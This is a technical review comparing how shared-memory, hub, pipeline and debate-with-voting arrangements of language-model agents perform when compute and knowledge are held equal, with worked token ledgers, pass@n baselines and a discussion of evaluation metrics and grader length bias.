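# Comparing shared memory, central broadcast, staged pipelines and debate with voting in language-model teams at equal compute

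## The four arrangements and the baselines they must beat

A multi-agent language-model system is a program that runs a language model several times on one task and passes text between the runs. The runs may divide the work, check one another's output, or answer the same question in parallel. People have built such systems for mathematics, programming, legal questions, data analysis and guiding factory workers, usually in the hope that several runs will catch errors that a single run makes. Several runs use more compute than one, and how much they help depends partly on how the program connects them.

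Copies of a language model are commonly connected in four ways. They may write to a shared memory, respond to a hub that sends them all the same material, work in a line where each refines the last answer, or criticise one another and vote. Comparisons between these arrangements can easily mislead, because a team often gets more documents or more attempts when its arrangement changes. Anyone choosing an arrangement needs to know what difference it makes when the model, the knowledge and the compute stay the same.

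An *agent* is a language model run with its own instructions and its own context, sometimes with tools such as a search function. The *context* is the text the model can read when it writes, including the instructions, the question, any documents and any messages from other agents. Each request to the model is a *call*. Between calls, the model keeps only what the program puts back into the context. Models read and write in *tokens*, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and a call's size is the number of input tokens the model reads and output tokens it writes. Two agents can be copies of the same model with different instructions, for example one with instructions about assembly order and another with instructions about part numbers.

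*Topology* is the rule that fixes which agent reads whose messages, in what order, and who decides the final answer. Authors disagree about how much the word covers. In *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, Tillmann (2025) uses it for a directed graph whose arrows show which agents can see each other's output, and treats decision-making separately. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) includes the schedule and the way the system combines its outputs. The broader definition suits a comparison better because the graph alone doesn't specify the schedule or how outputs are combined.

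### One question, four arrangements

*MICA* (Wen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) defined the four arrangements in a benchmark for a factory assistant. Suppose, roughly as in that benchmark, that a worker is assembling a small gearbox. The shaft is in the housing, a camera has identified the parts on the bench, and the worker asks which part comes next. Three agents, with instructions about assembly order, parts and faults, run the same model and can look up the same manual.

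In a shared-memory system, the program puts the question and the list of detected parts into a common store, also called a blackboard. The agents communicate only by reading this store and writing to it. The assembly agent might note that a spacer goes after the shaft in the manual's instructions. The parts agent, reading that note, might add that two spacers of different thickness are on the bench. An agent that reads the store later therefore finds more in it. Each agent submits a proposal, and a separate evaluator, which can be another model call or a fixed rule, picks one.

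Central broadcast removes that dependence on timing. A hub sends the same task state to all three agents at once, and they reply in parallel without seeing one another's replies. Only the hub reads all three, and it merges them into one answer, perhaps taking the order of assembly from one reply and the part number from another. Because the hub writes new text instead of choosing among finished proposals, as the evaluator in the shared-memory system did, it can produce an answer that no agent gave.

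In a staged pipeline, the agents work in a fixed order. The assembly agent reads the question and drafts an answer telling the worker to fit the spacer. The parts agent reads that draft and specifies the thin spacer. The fault agent reads the revised version, adds a warning about seating the spacer crooked, and sends the result to the worker. It decides the final answer only because it comes last. The agents pass along a single answer, so none of them compares alternatives.

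In debate with voting, each agent first reads the question and drafts an answer alone. Two drafts might name the spacer and one the large gear. Every agent then reads the other drafts, criticises them, revises its own and casts a vote, and the program counts the votes. If drafting, criticism, revision and voting each take a separate call, three agents need twelve calls, compared with three for the pipeline. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines criticism and revision in one call, in which each agent receives the others' answers and a request to update its own. Its agents almost always converged on one answer, so a separate vote would rarely change the result.

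The taxonomy that *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) takes from earlier work closely matches these four arrangements. Its layered structures correspond to the pipeline, its centralised structures to the hub, its decentralised structures to the debate, and its shared message pool to the blackboard.

### The baselines

The simplest baseline is one agent, which reads the question and the manual and answers in a single call. Du and colleagues added a variant in which a single agent criticises its own first answer and tries again. This helps separate the benefit of revising an answer from that of adding another agent. In their tests, self-criticism raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67.0% to 72.1% but lowered it from 77.0% to 75.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

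A harder baseline to beat is the independent vote: several agents answer without communicating, and the most common answer wins. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it as a way of getting more out of one model. They sampled many lines of reasoning for the same question, set the reasoning aside and counted only the final answers. For answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$ the result is

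$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

that is, the answer $a$ that occurs most often. Their hypothesis was that correct lines of reasoning, however different, agree on the final answer more often than faulty ones do. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B model rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. For debate this is the natural control, because a debate without the critique is an independent vote.

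Voting requires answers that a program can match and that can differ between runs. A program can match a short answer such as "the thin spacer", but not a paragraph of instructions, unless someone supplies a test for when two paragraphs agree. Temperature, a model setting, controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token, and at temperatures near zero repeated runs give nearly the same text. Wang and colleagues sampled at 0.5 or 0.7, while Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used 0.1 in *L-MAD*, a study of debate on yes-or-no legal questions. For two of their four models, the three-sample vote had exactly the same average accuracy as a single agent with a legal-reasoning prompt, probably because the samples were nearly identical. Such a vote is effectively a single agent using three times the compute, so beating it proves little.

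When the agents are specialists, the team must also beat a router, which sends each question to one suitable agent instead of to the whole team. Wen and colleagues built a router that is itself a language model. It chooses among five agents (for assembly, parts, maintenance, faults and everything else), the chosen agent looks up the evidence and answers, and a safety checker audits the result. The gearbox question would go to the assembly agent, and the others would not run. A team that cannot beat the router gains nothing from having its specialists talk. The router's weakness is that it can choose the wrong agent. In one case that Wen and colleagues describe, a maintenance question went to an agent for detecting parts, whose reply was factual but irrelevant.

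The call counts below assume three agents (or three specialists behind the router) and a model call wherever a hub or evaluator has to judge.

| System | What an agent reads besides the question | Who settles the answer | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | nothing | the agent | 1 |
| Independent vote | nothing | a count | 3 |
| Router | nothing | the chosen specialist | 2 |
| Shared memory | whatever is on the board | an evaluator or a rule | 4 or more |
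| Central broadcast | the hub's task state | the hub | 4 |
| Staged pipeline | the previous agent's output | the last agent | 3 |
| Debate with voting | all other drafts | a count | 6 to 12 |

### What a diagram leaves open

Draw the gearbox team as three circles, with arrows in both directions between every pair. The picture fits the debate. It fits equally well a team in which the assembly agent is in charge, the other two comment on its draft, and it alone decides. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, deal with this by listing seven things that a specification has to fix:

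1. The agents, and the form of what each takes in and puts out.
2. The graph of permitted messages, which may change from round to round. They reserve the word "topology" for this element.
3. Authority: for each kind of decision, either one named agent or a rule for combining several.
4. Synchronisation. Agents may act when a message arrives, all together in rounds, or independently with no common clock.
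5. Aggregation, meaning the function that turns several outputs into one, such as a vote, a mean, or selection by a lead agent.
6. Termination: a fixed number of rounds, agreement within some tolerance, or an outside limit such as time or budget.
7. Failure handling, for an agent that times out, returns garbage or goes on disagreeing. The system can retry, fall back on a default, drop the agent or abort.

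*Corrupting Ties* (2026) compares five networks, each with five agents running the same model. The fully connected and mesh networks vote, while the star, chain and cycle leave the decision to one designated agent. The design therefore cannot separate the effect of the graph from that of the decision rule when the mesh and the star perform differently. The star also differs from the hub in the gearbox example, although both would be drawn the same way. In the star, the central agent decides first and sends out its decision, so the others start with an answer as well as a task.

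The word "chain" is also imprecise. In the pipeline that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov define, each stage works from its predecessor's output. In *COOP²* (2026), the agents in a chain also speak in order, but each one sees every earlier message. Shared memory can also make a communication diagram inaccurate. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) notes that agents in a sparse star may still see everything if they share an environment that all of them can read. That study avoids the problem by letting agents communicate only with their direct neighbours.

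How much can the decision rule matter when the graph stays put? Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, ran the same three-agent debate on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and changed only the way it reached a decision. Under voting, several solutions stay open until the agents vote. Under consensus, the agents work on one shared solution until enough of them agree. On MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, the voting rules averaged 54.8% and the consensus rules 28.4%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of specialised knowledge, consensus was ahead by 36.0% to 31.1%. (The voting averages leave out approval voting, which often ended without a decision.)

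Voting also took more rounds than consensus, averaging 3.38 against 1.42, because agents could vote only after the third turn. The longer discussion might explain some of the gap on MuSR, but it seems unlikely to be the main cause. Kaesberg and colleagues found that extra rounds before a vote slightly lowered accuracy, though they tested this on a different dataset. Still, changing the decision rule also changed the number of rounds and the compute used.

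The better rule may also depend on the model. In the legal study by Nguyen and colleagues, the two larger models did better with consensus and the two smaller ones with voting. Qwen3-30B scored 88.5% with consensus and 84.8% with voting, while Qwen3-8B scored 87.2% with consensus and 89.4% with voting. The test had only 264 questions over three years, so the gap for Qwen3-8B amounts to about six questions. The pattern across the four models is suggestive, but it is weak evidence for a general claim about model size.

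A reported result for "debate" therefore describes a particular set of debate rules run on a particular model. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of debate and found no widely accepted definition of it. They count roughly a dozen interacting design decisions in any one system and call comparison across studies unreliable when those decisions are left implicit. Failure handling is probably the easiest of the seven elements to overlook; Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe it as typically implicit and ad hoc. If one system retries a malformed answer and another scores the same answer as wrong, their success rates will differ for a reason unrelated to how their agents communicate.

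### Where the arrangements come from

The first blackboard system, Hearsay-II, was developed for speech recognition between 1971 and 1976 (Nii, 1986, *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*), and many others followed by the mid-1980s. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes specialist programs for sounds, syllables, words and phrases that did not call one another directly. Each responded to changes in a common database and wrote its own hypotheses there. A scheduler ranked the waiting actions and ran the most promising one. A module named STOP ended the work when a complete sentence was rated highly enough or the resources ran out, and then selected the output. The term "blackboard" referred only to the database, and control and stopping were separate parts of the design from the start.

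Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*. A main agent posts requests on the board, and helper agents volunteer if they can help. Their replies go to a separate board that only the main agent reads, so that the helpers cannot influence one another. Despite the system's name, its information flow is closer to central broadcast than to the shared memory of the gearbox example.

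Wang and colleagues introduced the independent vote in 2022, and multi-agent debate followed in 2023. Du and colleagues compared debate with a majority vote from the start, using three agents and two rounds. On GSM8K, debate scored 85.0% and the vote 81.0%, with error margins of 3.5 and 3.9 points, so the gap could be noise. On arithmetic, debate led 81.8% to 69.0%, a gap much harder to attribute to chance. But each debating agent wrote at least two answers and read its peers' answers, while each voter wrote only one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the lead came from the criticism and how much from the extra calls.

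## Holding compute and knowledge equal

A fairer test than the one by Du and colleagues would give the vote as much compute as the debate. Its designers must choose a unit of compute, decide whether to equalise the compute allowed or the compute used, and give both sides the same knowledge.

Four studies handled compute and knowledge differently. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave every system the same cap on *thinking tokens*, the tokens a reasoning model generates before it answers. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, let a team finish, counted its output tokens, and compared it with as many independent agents as could run on that number of tokens. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov held the available information fixed and let compute vary. Wen and colleagues state that their four arrangements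 had identical compute budgets, but do not give the size of the budget or the unit they measured it in.

| Study | Rule for compute | Rule for knowledge | What still varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela | Same cap on thinking tokens | Same question and context | Tokens spent below the cap, length of prompts and answers |
| He and colleagues | Same average output tokens | The whole question for everyone, or a share of the facts for each agent | Input tokens |
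| Nechepurenko and Shuvalov | Same cap on each call, no common total | Same tools, prompt template and questions | Total tokens and cost |
| Wen and colleagues | "Identical compute budgets" | Same tools, prompts and frozen knowledge base | Latency and energy |

### What to count

A small example shows how much the unit of compute matters. Suppose four agents work on a question, and every call includes the question and the knowledge needed to answer it, which together take 2,000 tokens. Each answer takes 300 tokens. A ballot or an evaluator's pick takes so few that it is counted as zero.

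Four independent voters read 8,000 tokens in total. With shared memory, the agents write in turn, so they read 2,000, 2,300, 2,600 and 2,900 tokens, and the evaluator reads 3,200, for a total of 13,600. In central broadcast, the agents read 8,000 and the hub reads 3,200. In a pipeline, the first agent reads 2,000 and the other three read 2,300 each. In the debate, the agents first read 8,000 tokens to write their drafts. Each then reads the question and all four drafts, criticises them and revises its own in the same call, which adds 12,800. Before voting, each reads all four revised answers, which adds another 12,800.

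| Arrangement | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Equivalent single agents, by output | Equivalent single agents, by all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 2,000 | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent vote | 4 | 8,000 | 1,200 | 4 | 4 |
| Shared memory | 5 | 13,000 | 1,200 | 4 | 6.2 |
| Central broadcast | 5 | 11,200 | 1,500 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Staged pipeline | 4 | 8,900 | 1,200 | 4 | 4.4 |
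| Debate with voting | 12 | 33,600 | 2,400 | 8 | 15.7 |

A fair comparison for this debate is a vote among eight agents if only output tokens are counted, or nearly sixteen if all tokens are counted. The gap widens with team size because every agent reads every draft. With $n$ agents, a question of $q$ tokens and answers of $a$ tokens, the debate's input is $3nq + 2n^2a$ tokens. Eight agents would read 86,400 tokens in the debate and 16,000 in the vote.

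Tran and Kiela ask whether splitting a line of reasoning among agents works better than keeping it in one, and counting thinking tokens suits that question. But the count excludes prompts and final answers, so it leaves out the compute agents use to read each other's messages, which is a large omission for a study of communication.

Output tokens are a reasonable proxy for time and price, because a model writes one token after another but can read its input in parallel, and providers usually charge more for output. For a reasoning model, the count should include the thinking. If each agent thinks for 1,000 tokens before it answers or votes, a vote no longer uses a negligible number of tokens, and the debate in the ledger uses as much output as 11 single agents. But an output count leaves out reading. He and colleagues point out that every message an agent reads uses tokens that independent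 agents could have used, yet they grade their teams on output tokens alone.

Counting all tokens includes what agents read but weights input the same as output, which overstates the resources used by arrangements whose agents read a lot. Comparing monetary cost corrects for this by weighting tokens by price. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the debate in the ledger costs as much as 13 single agents. However, the result changes with the price list.

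The price also depends on *prompt caching*. A provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt starts the same way. Suppose a repeated token costs a tenth of a new one, and every prompt in the ledger starts with the question and knowledge. The vote's input then costs as much as 2,600 new tokens and the debate's as much as 13,800, so the ratio of the debate's input price to the vote's rises from 4.2 to 5.3. If the answers under discussion come next, in the same order in every prompt, the four agents share those as well and the ratio falls to 2.8. Calls sent at the same moment may miss the cache. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov make a similar point about their own system, saying that better caching could lower the cost of one arrangement without changing its architecture. Because the agents do the same work in all three cases, a published comparison should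 give token counts as well as the bill.

Energy is a physical quantity, and it allows comparisons between models of different sizes. But it depends on the hardware, and people who use a hosted model usually can't measure it. Wen and colleagues ran their system on their own machine, measured the graphics processor's power draw and subtracted its idle draw.

The published energy figures are per successful answer, which mixes compute with accuracy. On general questions, central broadcast used 5.13 kilojoules per success and succeeded on 12.5% of questions, while shared memory used 2.03 kilojoules and succeeded on 31.25%. If these figures are total energy divided by the number of successes, both methods used about 0.64 kilojoules per question, and the difference comes from accuracy. On that assumption, debate used about 1.6 kilojoules per question, so the identical budgets, whatever they limited,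 did not equalize energy use.

Token use in real systems can also differ greatly from a ledger like this one. In the experiment by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, three independent agents used 15,362 tokens per question, a debate 36,015 and a three-stage pipeline 55,253. The pipeline used more tokens than the debate and 3.6 times as many as the independent agents, although the ledger puts the pipeline and independent agents almost level. It used so many because each stage read the question, the results of tool calls and the accumulated context, and this input was much longer than the text the agents wrote. A ledger helps in planning an experiment, but measuring the tokens it actually used requires logs.

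### A cap or actual spending

Tran and Kiela gave the single agent the whole cap and divided the same cap among the agents of a team, but did not require any system to use all of it. With a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens, this hardly mattered. Qwen3-30B, an open model, used between 800 and 1,000 tokens per question in every arrangement on FRAMES, a set of questions that each require several facts. With a cap of 10,000, the single agent used 1,307 tokens, a pipeline 1,808, a debate 4,061, and a group of independent agents with a judge 5,571.

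A team of four agents with different roles used 4,850 tokens under the same cap, or about 1,200 each, which is close to what the single agent used. This is probably because a model stops reasoning once it is ready to answer, and each additional agent starts from scratch.

Unequal token use is a bigger problem for the comparison when the system that used more tokens wins. In Tran and Kiela's results, the single agent generally matched or beat the teams at all but the smallest cap while using fewer tokens, so exact matching would be unlikely to reverse the conclusion. If the debate had won under the 10,000-token cap, the result would have been ambiguous, because the debate had done three times as much thinking.

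Nechepurenko and Shuvalov reject giving every arrangement the same total number of tokens. They argue that a pipeline that carries context through three stages necessarily uses more tokens than three agents that see only the question, so a common total would cut some arrangements short or pad others out. They limited each call to 1,500 output tokens and reported the total for each arrangement.

Comparing arrangements without matching their compute tests them as people would actually run them, and it can settle some comparisons. If an arrangement uses more compute and still does worse, it is the worse choice. But when the arrangement that uses more compute does better, its lead might come from the extra compute, and the only way to find out is to give the other arrangement the same amount.

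The paper describes its token budget inconsistently. Its introduction lists the budget per question among the things held constant. The paper also reports that no arrangement triggered the safety stop at 12,000 tokens per question, yet every arrangement averaged more than 15,000. The reported totals are probably the better guide to actual token use.

A cap is also useful only if the model stays within it. For Google's Gemini models, Tran and Kiela used the thinking-budget setting, which Google's documentation describes as a guide, not a hard limit. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a budget of 100 tokens on MuSiQue, another set of questions that require several facts. The reported thinking was 84 tokens for the single agent and 320 for the pipeline, so the pipeline's lead at that budget is hard to interpret.

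The reported counts are doubtful too. Tran and Kiela also estimated token counts from the thoughts that Gemini returned, assuming ten tokens for every seven words. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 10,000 tokens, the reported counts were almost equal, at 1,687 for the single agent and 1,681 for the pipeline. The visible thoughts came to about 359 tokens for the single agent and 977 for the pipeline, almost three times as many. With a budget of 100, the pipeline's reported count was 84, but its visible thoughts came to about 670 tokens. The visible text may be only a summary of the model's thinking, so neither count is certain to be right. Two experimenters who used different counts could therefore disagree about whether the same two systems used equal numbers of tokens.

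A single agent may also stop before it has made good use of its budget. To test this, Tran and Kiela told the single agent to look for ambiguities in the question, propose interpretations and choose one before answering. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the largest budget, its reported thinking rose from 1,687 to 3,000 tokens. The change improved accuracy mostly on the Gemini models, with no consistent gain on the open ones. Part of a team's gain on Gemini may therefore come from more thinking, which a longer prompt can also produce in a single agent. Experimenters who run an open model on their own server avoid the accounting problem because they can count every token.

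### The equal-budget ladder

He and colleagues need no cap, because they measure the team first and then build an opponent of the same size. If a team spends $k$ output tokens on a question and an independent agent spends $c_1$ on average, the team's budget is worth

$$n_B = \frac{k}{c_1}$$

independent agents. For the debate in the ledger, $n_B$ is 2,400 / 300, or 8. The team's accuracy $Y$ then has to beat three references in order:

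1. $V(1)$, the accuracy of one agent.
2. $V(n_B)$, the accuracy of a majority vote among $n_B$ independent agents.
3. $T(n_B)$, their pass@n, which is the probability that at least one of them is right.

A team reaches a level only if a statistical test, paired by question, confirms its lead at that level and every level below. Beating one agent shows that the extra tokens helped, and beating the vote as well shows that they helped more than repeated sampling would have.

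To see how far apart the upper two levels can be, take questions with two possible answers and agents that are each right with probability 0.6, independently of one another. A vote among five is right when at least three of them are:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.683.$$

The probability that at least one of the five is right is $1 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.990$.

Pass@n is used as the top level because no rule that picks one of the agents' answers can exceed it. Suppose a rule receives the answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of $n$ independent agents and must return one of them. It can be right on a question only if at least one of the answers is right, so its chance of success on that question is at most the chance that at least one agent succeeds. Averaged over all questions, its accuracy is at most $T(n)$. This holds however the rule chooses, whether it counts votes,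 weighs the agents' confidence, or uses a judge that reads all their reasoning.

An evaluator that picks from $n$ independent proposals therefore cannot exceed their pass@n. The proof does not cover a hub that writes a new answer, or agents that revise their answers after reading one another's. Either can produce a correct answer that was not among the independent proposals.

Pass@n is a hard standard to meet, though. In the two-answer example, the five agents give both possible answers between them about 91% of the time. Pass@5 counts each of those cases as a success, even though you can't tell from the five answers which one is right. A team that scored 0.80 would fall far short of the top level, but it would comfortably beat the vote and could be well worth using.

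How severe the standard is depends on how success is spread across the questions. If $p_x$ is the probability that an agent gets question $x$ right, then

$$T(n) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\left[(1 - p_x)^n\right].$$

With $p_x = 0.6$ on every question, this gives the 0.990 above. Suppose instead that the agents always get the same 60% of the questions right and always get the others wrong. Single-agent accuracy and pass@5 are then both 0.6, because repeated attempts never help. An experimenter therefore can't calculate the reference from average accuracy and has to run the independent agent many times on each question. He and colleagues used 32 runs per question in their main test with split information. This takes a lot of compute, but the same runs can serve as the reference for every arrangement tested.

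How hard each level is to beat also depends on the task. When every agent sees all the information, a single agent is often right, and pass@n soon approaches its ceiling. When the decisive facts are spread across agents, each independent agent receives only one team member's share, and most vote for the same wrong answer. Beating the vote is then easy, so pass@n is the informative test. In He and colleagues' experiments, earlier team methods did not beat the vote on shared-information tasks, while teams that forwarded their facts exceeded pass@n on split-information tasks.

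Exceeding pass@n is not always proof of better answers, however. A team of four that writes very briefly might have a budget worth only two ordinary agents. Even a simple selector among its four answers could then beat $T(2)$. He and colleagues deal with this by comparing a system $X$ with a reference system $R$ and dividing the difference in their margins over pass@n into two parts:

$$[Y_X - T(n_X)] - [Y_R - T(n_R)] = (Y_X - Y_R) + [T(n_R) - T(n_X)].$$

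The difference between two systems' margins over pass@n has two parts, the gain in accuracy and the effect of a different budget. Suppose $X$ scores 0.80 with a budget of four agents, where pass@n is 0.70, and $R$ scores 0.75 with eight agents, where pass@n is 0.78. Their margins over pass@n are +0.10 and −0.03. Of the 0.13 difference, 0.05 comes from $X$'s higher accuracy and 0.08 from its smaller budget. Compared with the pass@n for $R$'s budget, $X$'s score is only 0.02 higher. He and colleagues attribute the improvement to accuracy alone only if a test confirms that this 0.02 margin is positive.

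### The same knowledge

Equal compute doesn't make a comparison fair if one side has read more. Suppose three specialist agents each look up five passages in a gearbox manual, while a single agent looks up five in total. Both sides have access to the same manual, but the team may have seen fifteen different passages. If the team wins, the extra passages could be the reason.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, give this problem a formal treatment. They model a team as a network that takes in evidence from outside, passes messages forward and ends in one action $A$. Let $S$ be all the outside evidence, $Y$ the right answer and $\ell$ a measure of loss. Let $V(S;\ell)$ be the lowest expected loss that any decision-maker could achieve knowing $S$. Then for every such network

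$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A, Y)] \geq V(S; \ell).$$

The proof works because the evidence is the network's only source of information about the right answer. A single decision-maker with all the evidence could simulate every message and reach the same action, so the best possible decision-maker does at least as well as the network. Messages between agents can preserve or lose information about the answer, but only something from outside, such as another document or a test result, can add to it.

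Ao and colleagues conclude that when two systems differ in tools, retrieved context or transcript length as well as in arrangement, one cannot tell from their scores which difference mattered. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call this a non-identifiability theorem. In the original paper, it is a remark following a narrower theorem that, when all agents share the same evidence, choosing a network with limited communication amounts to choosing how to compress that evidence for the final decision. The remark hardly depends on the theorem, since two causes that change together are always hard to separate.

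Unequal access to knowledge can have a very large effect on scores. Ao and colleagues gave one agent, running GPT-4.1 mini, 200 multiple-choice questions about a synthetic knowledge base. It scored 24.3% without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one. If the system with the tool had also been a team, readers could easily have credited the 58-point gain to teamwork. Extra access can also lower scores. On 200 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the same model scored 90.7% alone and 87.2% with a Wikipedia tool. Unequal access can therefore make coordination look either more or less useful than it is.

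Coordination may still help when knowledge is equal, because the inequality compares a team with an ideal decision-maker, and a real model can overlook a fact in a document it has just read. Ao and colleagues themselves note that reasoning models can do better on the same evidence by using more computation. A debate might help in the same way, by making agents look at the evidence again. Experiments would have to test whether it helps more than a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

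Ao and colleagues also ask experimenters to match how much information can reach the final decision. Taken literally, this would exclude most comparisons between arrangements, since a hub reads four replies and the last agent in a pipeline reads one. The requirement matters most when the final agent sees only other agents' messages, because anything they left out is lost. Experimenters can easily guard against this by also giving that agent the original question and documents, as in the ledger, so that all the evidence is still available to it.

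Nechepurenko and Shuvalov matched outside information most closely. They gave every agent the same tools and, apart from its role, the same prompt template, and they turned off web search because its results change from one request to the next. Their comparison therefore tests how well an arrangement uses a fixed body of information, but leaves out any benefit from dividing up a search. Wen and colleagues also kept their knowledge base from changing between runs by freezing it. But each specialist in their router retrieves its own evidence, so specialists may see different passages from the same knowledge base.

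On split-information tasks, equal knowledge can mean that each agent knows as much as any other, or that the single agent used for comparison knows as much as the whole team. Comparing the team with an independent agent that has a quarter of the facts is fair only in the first sense. The second sense requires a full-information control, in which one agent receives all the facts. He and colleagues include one at equal budget. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) combines such controls with audits of the messages to separate information lost in communication from failures to use what arrived. If the full-information agent succeeds and the team fails, the facts probably got lost or distorted in communication. If both fail, better communication may not be enough.

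For retrieval tasks, the equivalent control is to log every passage the team finds and give all of them to the single agent and to each voter. This also affects the compute budget. If the gearbox passages are 200 tokens each and do not overlap, each voter reads 3,000 tokens of manual where a specialist read 1,000. The vote must then use fewer agents to stay within a budget that counts all tokens, but a budget that counts only output tokens leaves out the extra reading.

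## Measuring success, answer quality and latency

Even with equal compute and knowledge, which arrangement does best can depend on the measure. Among the four arrangements that Wen and colleagues tested, central broadcast came first on word overlap with a reference answer, agreement with the knowledge base, and accuracy as graded by another model, but last on task success. Agreement with the knowledge base was scored on only 128 of each arrangement's 160 answers. The other three measures cover all 160 answers and still disagree, so those three cannot all be measuring the same thing.

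### Rules, reference answers and a knowledge base

A program measures task success by applying a fixed rule to each answer and recording a pass or a fail. For the gearbox question, the rule might require the answer to name the thin spacer and no other part. This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it covers only what the rule mentions. It would pass an answer that names the thin spacer and then tells the worker to hammer it into place, and it would fail a correct answer that describes the spacer without naming it. The rule may also suit one arrangement's way of writing better than another's, so experimenters should read a sample of passes and failures from each.

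Word overlap needs no rule for each question, only a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If that sequence has $L$ words, the answer $m$ and the reference $n$, the usual score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

BLEU calculates the share of the answer's word sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the answer is shorter than the reference.

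| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| fit the thick spacer on the shaft next | no | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| use the thinner of the two spacers | yes | 0.27 | 0 |

The problem also occurs in longer texts. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, planted errors in correct answers to test different measures. In one 76-word answer about American independence, they changed only "July 4" to "August 5". The altered answer has the main date wrong but still scores a ROUGE-L of 0.97 against the original.

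Answer length also affects overlap. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L reached 0.3, a threshold from earlier work, and found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below that, whether or not they were right. This follows from the formula, since an $m$-word answer that contains the whole eight-word reference scores $16/(m+8)$, which drops below 0.3 once the answer reaches 46 words. BLEU has trouble with very short answers. According to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), a widely used implementation returns zero whenever the answer or the reference has fewer than four tokens, so "The thin spacer" could score zero against an identical reference.

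Overlap can work well for short items with few possible wordings. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, a simple overlap threshold matched human grades on 89.3% of list items, and a model grader matched them on 92.8%. Overlap would be reasonable for grading a list of part names, but not assembly instructions.

Wen and colleagues measure agreement with the knowledge base by matching phrases from the base in the answer. The score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the precision of those phrases and $R$ is the share of attribute categories they cover. This can expose an answer that departs from the manual's terms, but it doesn't account for how the phrases relate. "The spacer goes before the shaft" and "the spacer goes after the shaft" may contain the same phrases. The measure can also reward saying too much. If a part's entry has five categories and the question concerns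 one, a precise answer about that one has $P = 1$ and $R = 0.2$ and scores 0.33, while reciting the whole entry would score 1.

Checking an answer claim by claim avoids some of these problems. A model splits the answer and the reference into single claims, and a second step tests whether each claim in one follows from the other. Gharsallah and colleagues tried this on 100 questions, each with five answers containing progressively more errors. The correlation between score and error level was −0.83 when Llama 3.3 70B extracted the claims and a small dedicated model compared them, and −0.74 when Llama graded whole answers in one step. A perfect measure would be near −1. The method still needs a reference, and a true claim that the reference omits can lower the score.

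### Grading by another model

A model grader reads an answer and scores it, or reads two and picks the better one. It can accept a paraphrase and assess qualities, such as helpfulness, that are hard to write as rules. Some known biases matter little when comparing arrangements. A grader that favours text from its own model family, for example, should favour every arrangement about equally, because they all run the same model. A bias towards longer answers is more worrying, because a hub that merges four replies may write more than an agent that answers alone. Wen and colleagues describe their hub's answers as longer and more templated than their router's.

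Graders tended to favour longer answers in two studies. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarised 200 science articles and four graders compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs. After the models rewrote their summaries to a fixed length, the slightly longer one won 57%. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that in medical question answering, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after allowing for which model wrote it.

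Neither result proves the graders wrong, since a longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of length by asking the same two models for concise, default or detailed answers. Scores rose with length, but the detailed answers had more chances to meet the grading criteria, and some of the added detail was presumably useful.

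A cleaner test pads an answer without improving it. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did this with 50 pairs in which the longer answer was about 2.8 times the length of the other and an unbiased grader should have called a tie. It measured length bias as the share of pairs in which the grader picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. The bias ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o, the grader that Wen and colleagues used, was nearly neutral at −0.04. This makes length bias a less likely explanation for broadcast's high grades in their benchmark, although 50 pairs is a small test and their grader scored answers instead of choosing between two.

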